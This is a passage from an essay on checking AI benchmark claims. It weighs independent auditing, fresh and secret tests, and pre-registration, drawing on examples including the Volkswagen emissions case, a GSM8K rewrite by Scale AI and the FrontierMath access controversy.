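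Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October, and METR will publish its risk assessments. This access could let METR see the relevant records, but its announced purpose is to assess risk, not to check every advertised score. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), Aswad questions whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight.

Another constraint is the number of people who can do this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for rapid growth in auditing capacity, credible oversight of the auditors and clear liability rules. It also proposes standard levels of assurance, so that readers know what a given audit can and cannot show. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also changing faster than the techniques for evaluating them. Counting logged checkpoints would be one of an auditor's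 easier jobs, because it requires little knowledge of how the model works.

### Better tests instead of disclosure

Requiring and checking disclosure would be unnecessary if outsiders could test the models properly. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced pollution while it lasted. In 2014, engineers led by West Virginia University reported that one of the company's car models emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. They discovered this without Volkswagen's records or cooperation.

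Similar tests work for language models. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new arithmetic problems in the style of the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading ones showed little sign of overfitting. A buyer with those results could correct a model's score without asking how its developer had used GSM8K. The correction would account for paraphrases of GSM8K problems that the developer's own search had missed, and the developer could not distort it by lying on a form.

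This is a strong argument for spending money on tests before paperwork. It also fits Held's complaint that people can rarely act on the details of a model's development. But each kind of better test depends on some facts about who had access to it and when.

A secret test prevents training on its questions only if the developer never sees them. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a striking score for o3 on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark made by Epoch AI. People who had thought the problems were secret then learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to many of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch was preparing a separate held-out set. There is no proof that OpenAI broke the agreement.

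Even an independent owner of a secret test usually has to send the questions to the developer's computers, because the developer will not hand over the weights. Someone must then confirm that the developer did not keep the questions. The owner also needs to report how many versions the developer submitted, since picking the best of 20 inflates a score on a secret test just as it does on a public one. A company could still train on thousands of imitations of the questions, even if the test were secret and submissions were limited.

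Fresh tests avoid much of this, because nobody can train on a question before it exists. Their advantage is temporary because, as Zhang and colleagues note, later models may train on the new questions, so test writers have to keep producing more. This costs money, and the changing test makes progress hard to follow. To know whether a test is fresh for a particular model, readers also need to know when the model was last trained, including any update after release. A lower score on a fresh test may also reflect harder questions, as with Fixit. The engineers who tested Volkswagen's cars could measure the excess pollution from outside, but only the company's admission established the cause.

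Pre-registration deals with choices that the other two methods leave open. Before running a test, the developer would record the benchmark, the exact model, the set-up and the number of runs, so it could not later report whichever set-up happened to do best. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) found that, among large heart-disease trials funded by the US government, 17 of the 30 published before 2000 showed a significant benefit. After 2000, when registration had become usual, only 2 of 25 did. Other research practices changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

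Someone also needs to compare the registered plan with the report. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals. They wrote to the journals about serious discrepancies in 58 of the trials, but the journals published only 23 of the letters. In the STREAM reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues already ask developers what results would have disproved their conclusions and whether they registered those conditions in advance.

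An AI developer can evade registration more easily than a medical researcher can, because it could run the test privately in an afternoon, see a good score and register its plan the next morning. Only a trustworthy record of earlier runs would show whether the developer registered the plan before first running the test.

Better tests could therefore require less disclosure. If an outside body held the questions, ran the test once on a fixed model and published its own access record, the developer would need to add only whether it had practiced on similar tasks and who had paid for the test. A developer that cited a public benchmark it had used for years would have to complete the full form. This would reward companies for using better tests and leave auditors more time for the scores that need checking.
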